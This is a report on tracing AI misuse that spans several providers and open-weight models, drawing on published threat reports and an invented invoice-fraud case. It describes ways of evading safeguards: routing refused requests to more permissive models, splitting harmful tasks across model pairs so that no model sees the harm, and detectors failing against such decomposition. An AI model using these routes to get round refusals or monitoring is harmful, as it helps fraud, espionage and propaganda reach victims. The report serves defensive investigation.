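# Attributing AI Misuse That Spans Several Providers and Open-Weight Models

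## The parties to a case and what attribution means

Attribution, in computer security, means tracing hostile activity back to the people behind it. When those people use AI, investigators also have to trace the model. Hackers, fraudsters and propagandists often combine chatbots from several companies with models they run on their own machines, and each company keeps records only of its own customers. Ben Nimmo, a principal investigator at OpenAI, told reporters that investigators therefore get "just a glimpse" of how an operator uses any particular model, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks*.

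The operator is the person or group carrying out the misuse. A provider is a company that runs a model and gives customers access to it through an app or a programming interface (API) that lets other software send requests.

### An invented case

A gang sets out to trick freight companies into paying false invoices. It plans the scheme on a chatbot from a provider called Alder. It uses a coding model from Birch, another provider, to write the software that sends the messages and sorts the replies, and it buys that access from a reseller who holds a Birch account. The gang uses a third model, Cedar, for the bulk of the work, which is writing 200,000 emails in nine languages. Cedar's developer published it for download, so the gang gets a copy from a model-hosting site, a public library of model files, and runs it on a server rented from a cloud company.

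Cedar is an open-weight model. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with the weights file and enough computing power can run the model without asking its developer. Running a model on hardware you own or rent is called self-hosting. Cedar's developer receives no prompts or payments from the gang, and no other sign that it exists. Alder and Birch answer every request on servers they control, so they can keep telemetry, which means records of accounts, prompts, outputs, payments and connections.

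| Party | What it can know | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Alder (provider) | The gang's accounts, connections and planning conversations | The code and the emails |
| Birch (provider) | The coding requests, under the reseller's account | Who the reseller's customers are |
| Reseller | Who paid, and perhaps what they asked for | The planning and the emails |
| Model-hosting site | That someone downloaded Cedar, perhaps without an account | Everything after the download |
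| Cloud company | Who rented the server, how they paid, when they connected | Normally, what Cedar wrote on it |
| Email services and social networks | Sending accounts, messages, recipients | Which model wrote the text |
| Security firms | Messages, domains and malicious files from their clients' systems | The prompts |
| Victims | The emails they received and the money they sent | Nearly everything else |

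The reseller is an intermediary, a business between the operator and the provider. Cloud platforms that offer other companies' models are also intermediaries, as are routing services that pass each request to one of many models. If the reseller keeps only billing records, not prompts, Birch is unlikely to match a suspicious request to a person.

Real investigations have to combine records in the same way. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) draws on both ChatGPT's telemetry and activity on the social network X. The telemetry included prompts in Simplified Chinese, connections through VPNs (services that hide where a user is) and work reports that the users wanted edited. On X, investigators found accounts posting the resulting cartoons and comments, and a group of accounts falsely claiming that ChatGPT had leaked their data. None of the accounts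 in that group appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so a search of ChatGPT's records for the text of their posts would have missed them. OpenAI connected them to the operation because, on X, they reposted the operation's material and quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours of the operation's accounts.

Another weakness of telemetry is that it preserves what operators typed, and operators may boast or lie. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, very likely in Cambodia, whose staff used ChatGPT to produce management reports. According to those inputs, the scammers were working on hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either figure. Another user, whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement, asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on covert influence work. The user's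 text mentioned DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese families of open-weight models, running on local machines. Such mentions are hearsay, but they are often the only trace of a self-hosted model in a provider's records.

Investigators match records across companies using indicators, which are technical traces such as an email address, a domain or a file's hash (a digital fingerprint) that others can search for in their own data. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes a cluster of Chinese-language accounts that OpenAI banned, whose activity overlapped with that of hacking groups tracked by the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity. In at least one case, the email address behind a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or opening malicious files. OpenAI had the sign-up record and outside researchers had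 the phishing emails, so the shared address linked the two. OpenAI passes some indicators on to other companies.

### Who, which model, and how much difference

Threat reports, which are published accounts of misuse by providers, security firms or governments, often fail to separate three questions. Actor attribution identifies the operator or links two sets of activity to the same operator. Model attribution identifies the model that produced an output or did a task. Contribution is the difference the model made, compared with what the operator would have achieved without it.

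Suppose a bank traces one of the freight payments and the police arrest the gang. That settles who did it, but if the gang had already wiped its rented server, nobody may ever learn whether Cedar or some other model wrote the emails.

Now suppose there is no arrest, and Alder's staff find the planning conversations. They know exactly which model helped with the plan, but all they know about the planner is a throwaway email address behind a VPN. Even a full confession and every log would not establish how much Cedar contributed, because the gang might have sent much the same emails using templates and an ordinary translation program. To judge what Cedar added, an investigator has to estimate how the scheme would have gone without it.

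OpenAI could only partly attribute the activity of the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with an address in Israel. In *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), OpenAI traced social media posts promoting the institute to ChatGPT accounts that very likely originated in Russia. The articles on the institute's website did not come from OpenAI's models. OpenAI reviewed a sample of 36 and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet. Other text on the site looked like machine translation from a Slavic language, but OpenAI did not name the tool used. A handful of real people in Israel also seem to have represented the institute, and OpenAI could not determine how they were related to the operators in Russia.

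One of the October 2025 cases had different gaps. OpenAI banned Korean-language accounts whose activity overlapped with a campaign described by the security firm Trellix. The campaign included targeted phishing of South Korean diplomatic missions. OpenAI could read everything the accounts had asked ChatGPT to do, but it found no evidence that its models had generated the campaign's malware. The overlap was consistent with what security researchers believe about North Korean hackers, but OpenAI said it could not independently attribute the activity to them.

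The answer to "who" can also vary in precision, from a country to an institution or a person. In October 2026 OpenAI exposed an operation that it attributed to Russian actors and another from Iran. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) notes that the company did not tie the Russian operation to a particular agency. OpenAI said the Iranian operation resembled the work of a commercial firm for hire, but did not name a firm. Four months earlier, OpenAI had been more specific about one of its two Chinese clusters, judging that the operators likely worked on the social media team of a private technology company with provincial governments as clients. It could not link the other cluster to an institution.

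The skill shown in an intrusion used to help identify who was behind it, because complex work pointed towards a well-funded state team and clumsy work made one less likely. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report from Claude's developer, Anthropic, states that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal" of who is behind an operation. Its cases include a lone activist and a state espionage operator who each sustained campaigns against many victims that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. The actor is therefore harder to identify when a model contributes much of the work.

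OpenAI and Anthropic measure contribution differently. In its October 2025 hacking cases, OpenAI asked whether its models had given operators any capability that they could not have found in public sources, and concluded that they had not. Anthropic looks for "uplift", or how much more harm an operator did with AI than without it, in speed, scale and depth. One operation can score near zero on OpenAI's test and high on Anthropic's. OpenAI judged that the Chinese-language phishing group gained no new capability from ChatGPT but used it to do existing work more efficiently, which Anthropic would count as speed. The results would differ even more for the freight gang's 200,000 emails, because false invoices are not new but a small gang could hardly write that many emails by hand.

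Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), who work at Anthropic, scored 832 accounts in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Each score runs from 0 to 100 and adds together the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm the actor asked for, and the observed or potential impact. They added the parts rather than multiplying them so that a zero in one part would not make the whole score zero. For example, an actor who has built working malware but has no known victim still gets a score.

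The operator's technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score, at 0.28, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. Guru and colleagues calculated the scores from activity on Anthropic's products, supplemented by threat intelligence, so the scores would mostly leave out work that the same people did with another company's model or with one running on their own hardware.

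Impact also needs to be kept separate from contribution, because an operation can succeed for reasons unrelated to AI. OpenAI uses a six-point scale to grade how far influence operations (coordinated attempts to sway opinion while hiding who is behind them) reach real audiences. Most score 1 or 2. The Russian operation of October 2026 scored 5, the higher of the two that CyberScoop described. It ran a supposed Latin American think tank whose local employees produced original material, apparently without knowing that they worked for a Russian group. Their work may account for much of that score.

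An operator linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, had ChatGPT write seven tweets from one prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X, each on a different account. The most popular drew over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, and the least popular drew 57 on an account with 827. Because the model and prompt were the same, the difference in views was probably due to follower counts. Six tweets are a small sample, however, and view counts measure only audience, not the writing time ChatGPT saved the operator, which is also part of its contribution.

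### Confidence words

Analysts describe how probable their conclusions are in words that have a rough order. "Likely" means more probable than not, and "very likely" or "highly likely" means more probable still. Intelligence Community Directive 203, the analytic standard for US intelligence agencies, defines "likely" as 55 to 80 per cent and "very likely" as 80 to 95 per cent. OpenAI gives no figures in its reports of June and August 2026, so a reader can rank its judgements but cannot convert them into percentages.

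"Consistent with" is weaker than any of these, because the same evidence may be consistent with several other explanations. In the June 2026 case, an X account had posted images that accounts from an earlier Chinese operation had also shared. OpenAI called this "insufficient to conclusively establish a connection" but said it strengthened the impression of one.

"Unable to confirm" describes the limits of the analyst's records and gives no probability. The Chinese-language phishing group used ChatGPT to research how it might automate more of its work with DeepSeek, but OpenAI could not confirm whether the group went ahead, or with which model. The weight of "found no evidence" depends on where the analyst was able to look. Alder could truthfully report that it had found no evidence of the freight gang sending any emails, because the gang's emails never passed through Alder.

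### Threat reports since 2024

Providers began reporting misuse regularly in February 2024, when OpenAI and Microsoft published companion reports on how hacking groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia had used OpenAI's models. That May, OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) covered propaganda. Its subtitle already made a claim about contribution, namely that the operations had gained no significant audience from the company's services. The June 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described ten cases, and by that October the company said it had disrupted and reported over 40 networks. Anthropic published reports in March, August and November 2025. The November report, *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), concerned a group that the company describes as Chinese and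 state-sponsored.

In 2026, reports came out more often and covered more subjects. After a general report in February, OpenAI published reports on one or two operations at a time, in June, in August and twice in the autumn. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, dealt with distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* came eight days later and covered the Russian and Iranian cases. Anthropic's September report covered seven kinds of harm, including biological misuse and surveillance.

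The totals in these reports cannot be combined into a measure of misuse. OpenAI counts networks, while Guru and colleagues counted accounts. They picked their 832 accounts from a larger number of bans because those accounts had enough detail to classify. Anthropic chose its September cases as the most notable and novel it had found, and says they are not typical. Such selections do not show how common it is for an operator to use several companies' models at once.

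## How operators divide work among models, and what each model contributes

Nobody has published how often operators combine models, but the same few arrangements recur in the cases that companies have described. In October 2025 OpenAI said that it was increasingly disrupting operators who appeared to use several models. Axios reported that the operators in that batch typically planned with ChatGPT and then used other models to carry the plans out. OpenAI had the planning requests in its own records, but its evidence that the operators used other models was weaker. It could not confirm which other model was used in the Russian video case, and the Chinese phishing group may never have used a second model.

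### Recurring arrangements

According to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026), less skilled operators argue on forums about whether to use a commercial model, a paid service that bypasses a model's refusals, or a model on their own machine. More advanced operators use whichever suits the task, often several in one operation.

Operators sometimes turn to a second model because the first lacks a capability they need. Anthropic banned a person in northern Bangladesh who had rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news favouring the Awami League, a party that lost power in 2024. The operator used a program to request fixed batches of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 prompts for an image generator. Claude does not generate images, so Anthropic judged that the operator had "probably" taken the prompts to other companies' models. Anthropic had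 records of at least 1,500 image prompts and found matching videos on social media, but it did not identify the image model.

Anthropic could describe the roles more fully in the case of a Chinese studio that ran over 20 dating apps. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, posing as thousands of invented people. A small model from another company suggested replies for hired workers to send, and an image-editing model made profile pictures. The workers handled live video calls. Message counts don't show how much each part mattered, because one call with a real person may have reassured a doubtful user more than hundreds of messages did.

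Operators can also divide work by cost. EvilTokens, a phishing service that criminals pay to use, processes up to 5,000 stolen emails per victim. Check Point Research found that it used a small version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, to read the emails in bulk, a larger Llama to draft fraudulent emails, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to translate. Check Point Research concluded that the developers had kept the riskiest writing away from OpenAI because OpenAI monitors its service more closely. The design is consistent with that explanation, but price and language ability could account for much of it. Either way, OpenAI would mostly have seen requests to translate business emails. The Llama models ran on the servers of Groq, a hosting company, which could therefore have kept records of their use even though the models are open-weight.

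An operator may also send work to a different model to avoid a refusal. In May 2026 an Anthropic safety filter blocked a request for help with a grant application about making a virus more transmissible. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform's developer had built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the developer was back within days and changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models from the start. One of the developer's tests checked that prompts Claude would normally reject did not reach Claude. Scientists using such a platform may not know which company's model answered them.

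The software that does this sorting is part of a harness, which gives a model its instructions, tools and memory and can send tasks to different models. Models in a harness can pass work in both directions. Between December 2025 and February 2026, one operator broke into nine Mexican government agencies, using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for the intrusions and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to analyse the stolen data. GPT-4.1's analysis then supplied new tasks for Claude. Check Point Research could describe how both models were used because researchers had recovered material from the attacker's servers, including 1,088 prompts and 5,317 AI-executed commands. Anthropic's own telemetry would have shown a series of intrusion tasks and OpenAI's a series of documents to analyse, with little to show either company where its part of the work came from or went next.

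Some operators use one model to build a system and another to run it. A consultant, probably in Bamako, used Claude to engineer a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, covering roughly 25 million SIM cards. The finished platform runs on local models. Anthropic says its ban interrupted the design work but did not affect the platform already in use. In another case, a Chinese defence researcher built targeting software with Claude and connected it to a self-hosted model on an internal network. Anthropic could see that the second model existed but did not name it.

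### The "cyber special operations" case

The ChatGPT user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement called this work "cyber special operations". In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who became prime minister that month. She had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia. The user already had a six-part plan that included negative comments about Takaichi, complaints in the name of foreign residents, accusations of far-right sympathies and cheerful posts about life in Inner Mongolia. ChatGPT refused to advise on it, and the user stopped typing for a time. OpenAI saw all of this in its own records.

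At the end of October the user returned and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report. The report covered five of the plan's six parts, leaving out Inner Mongolia, and claimed that the operation had launched hashtags and asked Japanese influencers for support. OpenAI had only the user's word that the campaign had taken place.

Investigators could check one of the hashtags, an odd Japanese phrase meaning "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI found it in small numbers on X, Blogspot and the art-sharing site Pixiv from late October, next to images attacking Takaichi on the themes in the plan. In November a more idiomatic version of the phrase appeared with the same images. One YouTube channel used both versions on copies of the same video, which suggested to OpenAI that the same operators had corrected their wording. The user had described the themes to ChatGPT before the posts appeared, which makes it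 less likely that an official was taking credit for a stranger's campaign. The campaign in the status report was most likely real and the one the user had tried to plan.

There is less evidence about the models. OpenAI said that the posts it found did not appear to come from its own models. One Pixiv account had posted five cartoons, four of them labeled as AI-generated, so another company's image generator probably made some of them. OpenAI did not identify the generator.

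According to a separate monthly report that the user brought to ChatGPT, teams in the user's province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 and YOLOv8. OpenAI could not confirm this. The user's other updates described using AI for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing, mostly with locally run open-weight models. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 generate text, but YOLOv8 detects objects in images, so it could not have drafted a propaganda plan and would be more useful for monitoring.

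OpenAI did not claim that DeepSeek planned the campaign after ChatGPT refused, and its evidence does not establish this. Nothing in the account connects any of the three models with the Takaichi campaign. The user had a detailed plan before approaching ChatGPT, so the operators could have finished it themselves without a second model.

OpenAI's executive summary makes a slightly stronger claim than the case study, citing this operator as evidence that threat activity "is not always limited to one AI model". The labelled cartoons support that claim better than the user's unconfirmed list does. ChatGPT later edited the paperwork, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had contributed to the planning.

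### The "Stop News" case

In the "Stop News" case, OpenAI could follow the work up to the point where the operators switched to another model. OpenAI had first exposed this Russian operation in October 2024, when the operators were running websites that posed as news outlets in Africa and Britain. A year later, OpenAI reported that they had returned, apparently as part of a marketing company that also wrote advertisements for online gambling. They were now making short news videos in French praising Russia's role in Africa.

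| Stage | What OpenAI saw | What it inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Operators pasted in long Russian texts and asked ChatGPT for a video script, a French translation, a description and hashtags | Little; some of the scripts turned up in published videos |
| Video prompts | In the most elaborate cases, operators split a script into two-sentence pieces and had ChatGPT write a video prompt for each | The operators meant the prompts for another model |
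| Footage | Images in a published TikTok video corresponded to the prompts | A video model had made them; OpenAI could not confirm which |
| Newsreader | An AI-generated presenter whose appearance changed between January and June 2025 | The clips did not appear to come from OpenAI's models; the service was unknown |
| Captions | A French grammar mistake that was absent from ChatGPT's translation | The caption came from the audio, and nobody with good French had checked it |

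The match between prompts and footage is the best evidence in the case. A prompt alone shows only that someone intended to make a video. When the published footage follows the prompts scene by scene, the operator probably fed them to a video generator. The match does not identify the generator, because many services accept the same kind of written description. OpenAI had its own video model, Sora, at the time, and could check its records more easily than it could recognise footage from a competitor's model.

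The case also shows how a change of model can mislead anyone who looks at only one provider's records. In 2024 the operation used OpenAI's models to make unusually large numbers of images, but by 2025 its image requests had become rare. A provider that measured the operation's AI use by counting those images would have recorded a decline, even though the operators had added a newsreader and video footage made with other tools.

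The videos drew a modest response. The YouTube channel with the newsreader had about 255,000 views across 50 videos, and the 56 videos on TikTok averaged 105 likes each. OpenAI found no sign that other media had picked up the videos. Nobody could divide the views between ChatGPT and the unknown video model, because viewers received the script and the pictures together.

### Experiments with pairs of models

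Researchers can measure joint effects more easily in a laboratory, where they can run the same task with and without each model. In 2024 developers usually tested models for dangerous abilities one at a time, but Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt tested pairs in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024). Each pair combined a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) with a weaker open-weight model. The frontier model usually refused harmful requests, so it did only the harmless parts of the work, and the weaker model did the harmful part.

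Their best-known result concerns 300 tasks that called for a working program with a deliberate security flaw.

| Models | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus alone | 0% |
| Llama 2 70B alone | 2.0% |
| Llama 2 70B with Claude 3 Opus | 42.7% |
| Llama 2 70B with Claude 3 Haiku | 39.0% |
| Llama 2 13B with Claude 3 Opus | 4.0% |
| Mistral 7B alone | 24.3% |
| Mistral 7B with Claude 3 Opus | 49.7% |

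Dividing a task into steps might help even a single model, so Jones and colleagues also had each model do all the steps alone. Llama 2 70B then reached 3.3%, and Claude 3 Opus stayed at zero. The increase to 43% therefore came from combining the models.

The 43% comes from the pair that gained the most. Mixtral 8x7B, another open-weight model, improved only from 25% to 31% when paired with Claude 3 Opus. In a second experiment, on hacking scripts, the best pair succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 11% for the better of its two models alone. In a third experiment, the models wrote tweets meant to turn particular readers against a politician. Pairing helped by 5 points with one reader and by 33 when the same tweets had to work on two. Jones and colleagues took this as a sign that combining models matters more for harder tasks, although GPT-4 simulated the readers.

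GPT-4 also judged the code, and Claude 3 Opus had written the coding tasks. Jones and colleagues did not try very hard to get around the frontier models' refusals, so a determined operator might have managed some tasks with one model. All these models are now obsolete, and the percentages are no guide to current ones. Jones and colleagues expected the danger to grow as both models in a pair improved. The danger could also shrink in relative terms, because an operator whose open-weight model can do the whole job has less need for a second one. Mixtral, which did best alone, gained little from being paired with another model.

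*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) extends this result and points out a flaw in an earlier test of such methods. Dividing up the test's questions could not show any benefit because strong models answered them directly. The paper's own measure accounts for a task's difficulty and whether the strong model refuses it. The researchers also built a detector that stored the most worrying requests it had seen, but it had more trouble spotting harmful tasks that users had divided into innocent-looking questions than ordinary attempts to get around a refusal. A provider may therefore fail to notice its own part of a combined operation.

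*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) describes combining models during training rather than during use. An operator fine-tunes an open-weight model on a frontier model's harmless answers, then uses it without the frontier model. Investigators who found the fine-tuned model in use would not see the frontier model's contribution.

Tests of single models are more reassuring about fraud. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) reports that even the most helpful models rarely gave better information than a basic internet search. How usable the help was depended much more on the choice of model than on the trick used to get round its refusals, with estimated effects ranging over 4.82 points between models and 0.03 between tricks. A small Llama model without its safety restrictions scored higher than most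 of the safety-trained models. These tests cover models used alone, and in Jones and colleagues' experiments, what a model offered alone was a poor guide to what it offered in a pair.

### Adding, removing and replacing a model

The freight gang example shows why the two kinds of test disagree. Suppose the gang needs false invoices that refer to real shipments and read naturally in nine languages. Birch's model is good with shipping records, and Cedar's is good with languages. With neither model, the gang produces no usable invoices. With either one alone, 5% of its invoices are usable, and with both, 45% are.

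Birch's staff test their model by itself and find that it adds 5 percentage points to the gang's success rate. Cedar's developer gets the same result for Cedar. With both models, the gang succeeds 45% of the time. If Birch bans the gang, which still has Cedar, the rate falls to 5%, a drop of 40 points. The drop would be the same if the gang lost Cedar and kept Birch.

The solo results add up to 10 points and the losses add up to 80, so neither sum matches the total of 45. The difference comes from the 35 points that the gang gets only when it has both models. The solo tests leave those points out, and each removal test includes all of them, so the losses count them twice.

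The Shapley value, a standard method in economics for dividing a joint result, averages what each participant adds over every order in which the participants could join. Birch adds 5 points if it joins first and 40 if it joins second, for an average of 22.5. Cedar gets the same, and the two shares add up to 45. The method would be sensible for splitting a bill, but Birch can't use it to work out what a ban would achieve.

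To estimate a ban's effect, Birch needs to know what the gang would use instead. If the gang could switch to a free model that succeeded 42% of the time, the ban would lower its success rate by only 3 points. If the best substitute succeeded 10% of the time, the drop would be 35 points. Birch's logs would look the same in both cases.

In the coding experiment, for example, Claude 3 Opus scored zero alone, yet Llama 2 70B scored about 40 points higher with it than without it. Replacing Opus with Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model in the same family, lowered the pair's score by less than 4 points, which is within the margin of error. Replacing the Llama model with a smaller one from its family lowered the score by nearly 39. On this task, then, the pair's score depended heavily on having a strong model to do the harmless work, but hardly at all on which Claude model it was. Jones and colleagues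 connect their results with marginal risk, the danger a model adds to a world that already contains other models. That danger changes whenever someone releases a new model, so they recommend that developers keep testing old models in new combinations.

How much a project needs a model can also change over time. If Anthropic had banned the consultant in Mali before the surveillance platform was built, the project might have stalled or needed a team of engineers. By the time of the ban, the platform could run without Claude.

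### The claim of "no novel capability"

Providers often say that their model gave an operator no new capability. Of its three October 2025 hacking cases, OpenAI stated this outright only in the Chinese phishing case, writing that its model "did not introduce novel offensive capabilities." For the Russian-speaking and Korean-speaking groups, it said only that it had found no evidence that its model provided such capabilities.

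The Russian-speaking group was developing malware. ChatGPT refused its openly malicious requests, so the group asked for pieces of code that had legitimate uses. OpenAI believed the group then assembled them elsewhere. Every piece may well have been publicly available. But OpenAI also said that it could not verify anything the group did outside its platform, so it could not measure how useful the pieces were once assembled or tell whether another model had helped. In the invented example, Birch could also truthfully say that its model had given the gang nothing new, even though the gang would lose 40 points without it.

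There is still a good case for the claim. A provider deciding what to block needs to know whether the person could have got the same thing elsewhere. If so, refusing may inconvenience many legitimate programmers and barely slow the criminal. The operators in these cases were also skilled. Many of the Russian-speaking group's requests required deep knowledge of Windows, which suggests that ChatGPT was saving time for people who already knew what they were doing. Anthropic measures contribution by uplift, but it too found that none of the hacking operations in its September 2026 report depended on an entirely new technique.

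According to one of the user's status reports in the "cyber special operations" case, fewer than 150 of over 50,000 posts on Western platforms had drawn more than 300 shares or comments. If those figures are right, even a model that doubled the number of posts may have made little difference.

These arguments are strongest for techniques and single outputs. They are weaker for quantity, which changed most in Anthropic's cases, and weakest for combinations, where a substitute for one model has to work with the others. "Publicly available" can mean public instructions for writing a program, which are a poor substitute for a model that writes and corrects the program in minutes, or it can mean another company's model, which may be a very good substitute. A reader needs to know which the provider meant.

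Judging a model by its refusals can also understate its contribution. On the virologists' platform, Claude blocked the requests that worried Anthropic most, but it wrote much of the code that sent such requests to more permissive models, because the developer had presented the job as a fix for excessive refusals. It also kept helping to edit the scientists' research papers.

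## Evidence that a particular model was used

Investigators need to know which model was used before they can judge what it contributed. Matching a provider's records to something the operator sent or published can settle the question. The style of a text or program usually only suggests an answer. Other kinds of evidence fall between these two in a rough order. For example, a full transcript on an attacker's server is stronger evidence than a model's name inside malware that may never have run.

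### Provider logs matched to a recovered output

Suppose Alder's logs contain a reply that its model sent to a user account, and a freight company gives Alder an email with the same four paragraphs. A match that long can't be a coincidence, so Alder knows that its model wrote the text, which account requested it, and when. OpenAI had a similar match when it traced six tweets from a single ChatGPT prompt to accounts on X.

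Only the provider can search its logs, although a victim or a security firm can send it text to look for. The provider also has to distinguish prompts from replies, because an operator may paste in an email that another model wrote and ask Alder's model to correct the grammar. The email then appears in Alder's logs almost word for word, even though Alder's model did little of the writing.

Logs also let a provider identify the version of a model. Anthropic could state that the operators in its September 2026 report used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and that its Fable and Mythos-class models appeared in only one misuse case, which involved distillation. Nobody outside the company could have established this from the operators' output, but the statement covers only the cases Anthropic found.

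A failed search is harder to interpret. The operator may have translated or rewritten the text, or reached the model through a cloud platform that keeps its own records. The provider may also have deleted the records before anyone asked for them.

A provider can use outside evidence to decide where to look in its own records. In the Mexican government case, researchers had recovered the attacker's prompts, and Anthropic investigated and banned the accounts, according to VentureBeat. The bans suggest that Anthropic found the same activity in its own records, and two matching sets of records are better evidence than either set alone.

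### Names, addresses and keys inside malware

Some malware queries a model while running on a victim's computer. It has to contain or fetch the address of a service and the name of a model, and often an API key, the secret string that identifies a customer. Anyone with a copy of the malware, including security firms and government response teams, can look for these details.

The best-known example is a program that Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, calls LAMEHUG and Google calls PROMPTSTEAL. CERT-UA found it after receiving reports on 10 July 2025 of suspicious emails to government authorities (The Hacker News, 2025). The emails impersonated ministry officials and carried it in an attached ZIP file. One of the malware's three variants had a file name that advertised an uncensored AI image generator.

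According to Google, the program guided its victim through a series of prompts for making images while it queried Hugging Face in the background. Hugging Face hosts open-weight models and offers a service that runs them. According to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking methods, the malware requested one-line Windows commands to collect documents and system information, ran them, and sent the results to the attackers. Its requests specified Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a programming model from Alibaba Cloud.

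That evidence identifies the model down to its version and size, and the identification is firmer than that of the operator. CERT-UA linked the activity to APT28, a Russian state hacking group, with only medium confidence, though Google named the group without that qualification. Alibaba probably had no record of the activity, because the requests went to Hugging Face.

The code is weaker evidence that Qwen's output was useful. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) presented malware of this kind as a new phase of AI misuse, and Google listed PROMPTSTEAL as "observed in operations". But iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* notes that Google did not confirm that the requests to the model worked reliably. In the incidents examined in Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI*, the model-generated code varied between runs and seems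 to have failed in several cases, sometimes because the model refused.

Hugging Face's logs could show whether Qwen responded to the malware's requests. Wiz notes that such requests probably left an audit log that the AI services could investigate. Identifying the customer might be harder. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* says that analysts had reported no credentials in the malware, and that nobody had established whether it carried an access token or registered for one while running. Hugging Face's free tier requires no credit card, so even an account name might not reveal who the customer was.

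Google was better placed to investigate PROMPTSPY, an Android backdoor that the security firm ESET first identified, because the malware uses a model that Google runs. PROMPTSPY sends the model a description of the phone's screen and carries out the taps and swipes it recommends. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) names the model as gemini-2.5-flash-lite. Google disabled the assets associated with the activity. The malware's operators can replace its Gemini key remotely, so a key from one captured copy may not lead to every account they used.

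Keys are also common in harmless software. SentinelOne's *LABScon25 Replay* describes how researchers searched a year of files on VirusTotal, a large public collection of suspicious files, for malware that uses AI. They looked for the distinctive patterns in providers' keys, and separately for prompts written into programs. The key search found over 7,000 files with more than 6,000 different keys. Most were innocent programs whose developers had left a key inside by mistake, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*. Searching for prompts and using a language model to assess their intent was more productive, and turned up MalTerminal, which may be the earliest known malware that uses AI.

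Even a genuine sample with a clear model name may not be evidence of a crime. PromptLock, ransomware that ran OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b locally, caused alarm in 2025 but turned out to be a research prototype from New York University.

An address can also mislead investigators about whether malware used a model. Akamai found malware whose control traffic imitated requests to a language model, including the "chat/completions" path that many AI services use. A network log might suggest that the malware was querying a chatbot, when it was communicating with its operators. Another backdoor, SesameOp, did contact OpenAI's real API, but used it to relay commands.

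Finding no AI service's address in the malware proves little. As Wiz points out, the attackers could have had a model write the code in advance and put it in the malware. They could then have tested the code, and the malware would not have needed to contact an AI service.

### Prompts and logs on an attacker's server

Some hackers leave the servers that run their AI agents open to the internet. Researchers can then read the prompts, the replies and the harness's settings. Police can get the same material by seizing a server.

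In October 2026, the security firm CrowdStrike described four groups that had been active between May and August. Their exposed servers showed mostly Claude and DeepSeek models. Geller (2026), in *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*, reports that two groups had sophisticated harnesses and two had simpler ones. Agents made decisions and executed commands during these campaigns, so the models did more than help write tools beforehand. The groups with simpler harnesses still broke into "numerous organizations". CrowdStrike concluded that the main limit on such campaigns was the budget for tokens (the units of text that providers charge for), not engineering skill.

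Requests to Claude probably left records with Anthropic or an intermediary. DeepSeek's models could have been run through the company's own API or, because they are open-weight, on someone else's hardware. Unless the server's settings include the address the harness sent requests to, an investigator cannot tell whether DeepSeek has any records to search.

Four groups are also too few to show which models hackers prefer, although the servers are good evidence about those four. Groups that leave their servers open may be less careful in general, and a more careful group might choose to host its own model.

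It is easy to confuse a harness, such as a coding agent, with the model it runs. CloudSEK found the open home folder of a financially motivated, Chinese-speaking operator who ran several coding agents as an "autonomous hacking crew". The agents included Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and two open-source programs, Hermes and pi. But an agent's name does not establish which model was used. DeepSeek, for example, publishes instructions for using its models inside Claude Code. An agent's settings and transcripts are better evidence of the model than its presence in a folder.

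Even a transcript can record the wrong model. If the operator bought access from a reseller, the transcript may show the model that the reseller advertised when a cheaper one produced the output. Asking the model doesn't solve this, because models often misidentify themselves. For example, DeepSeek-V3 sometimes introduced itself as ChatGPT when it first came out.

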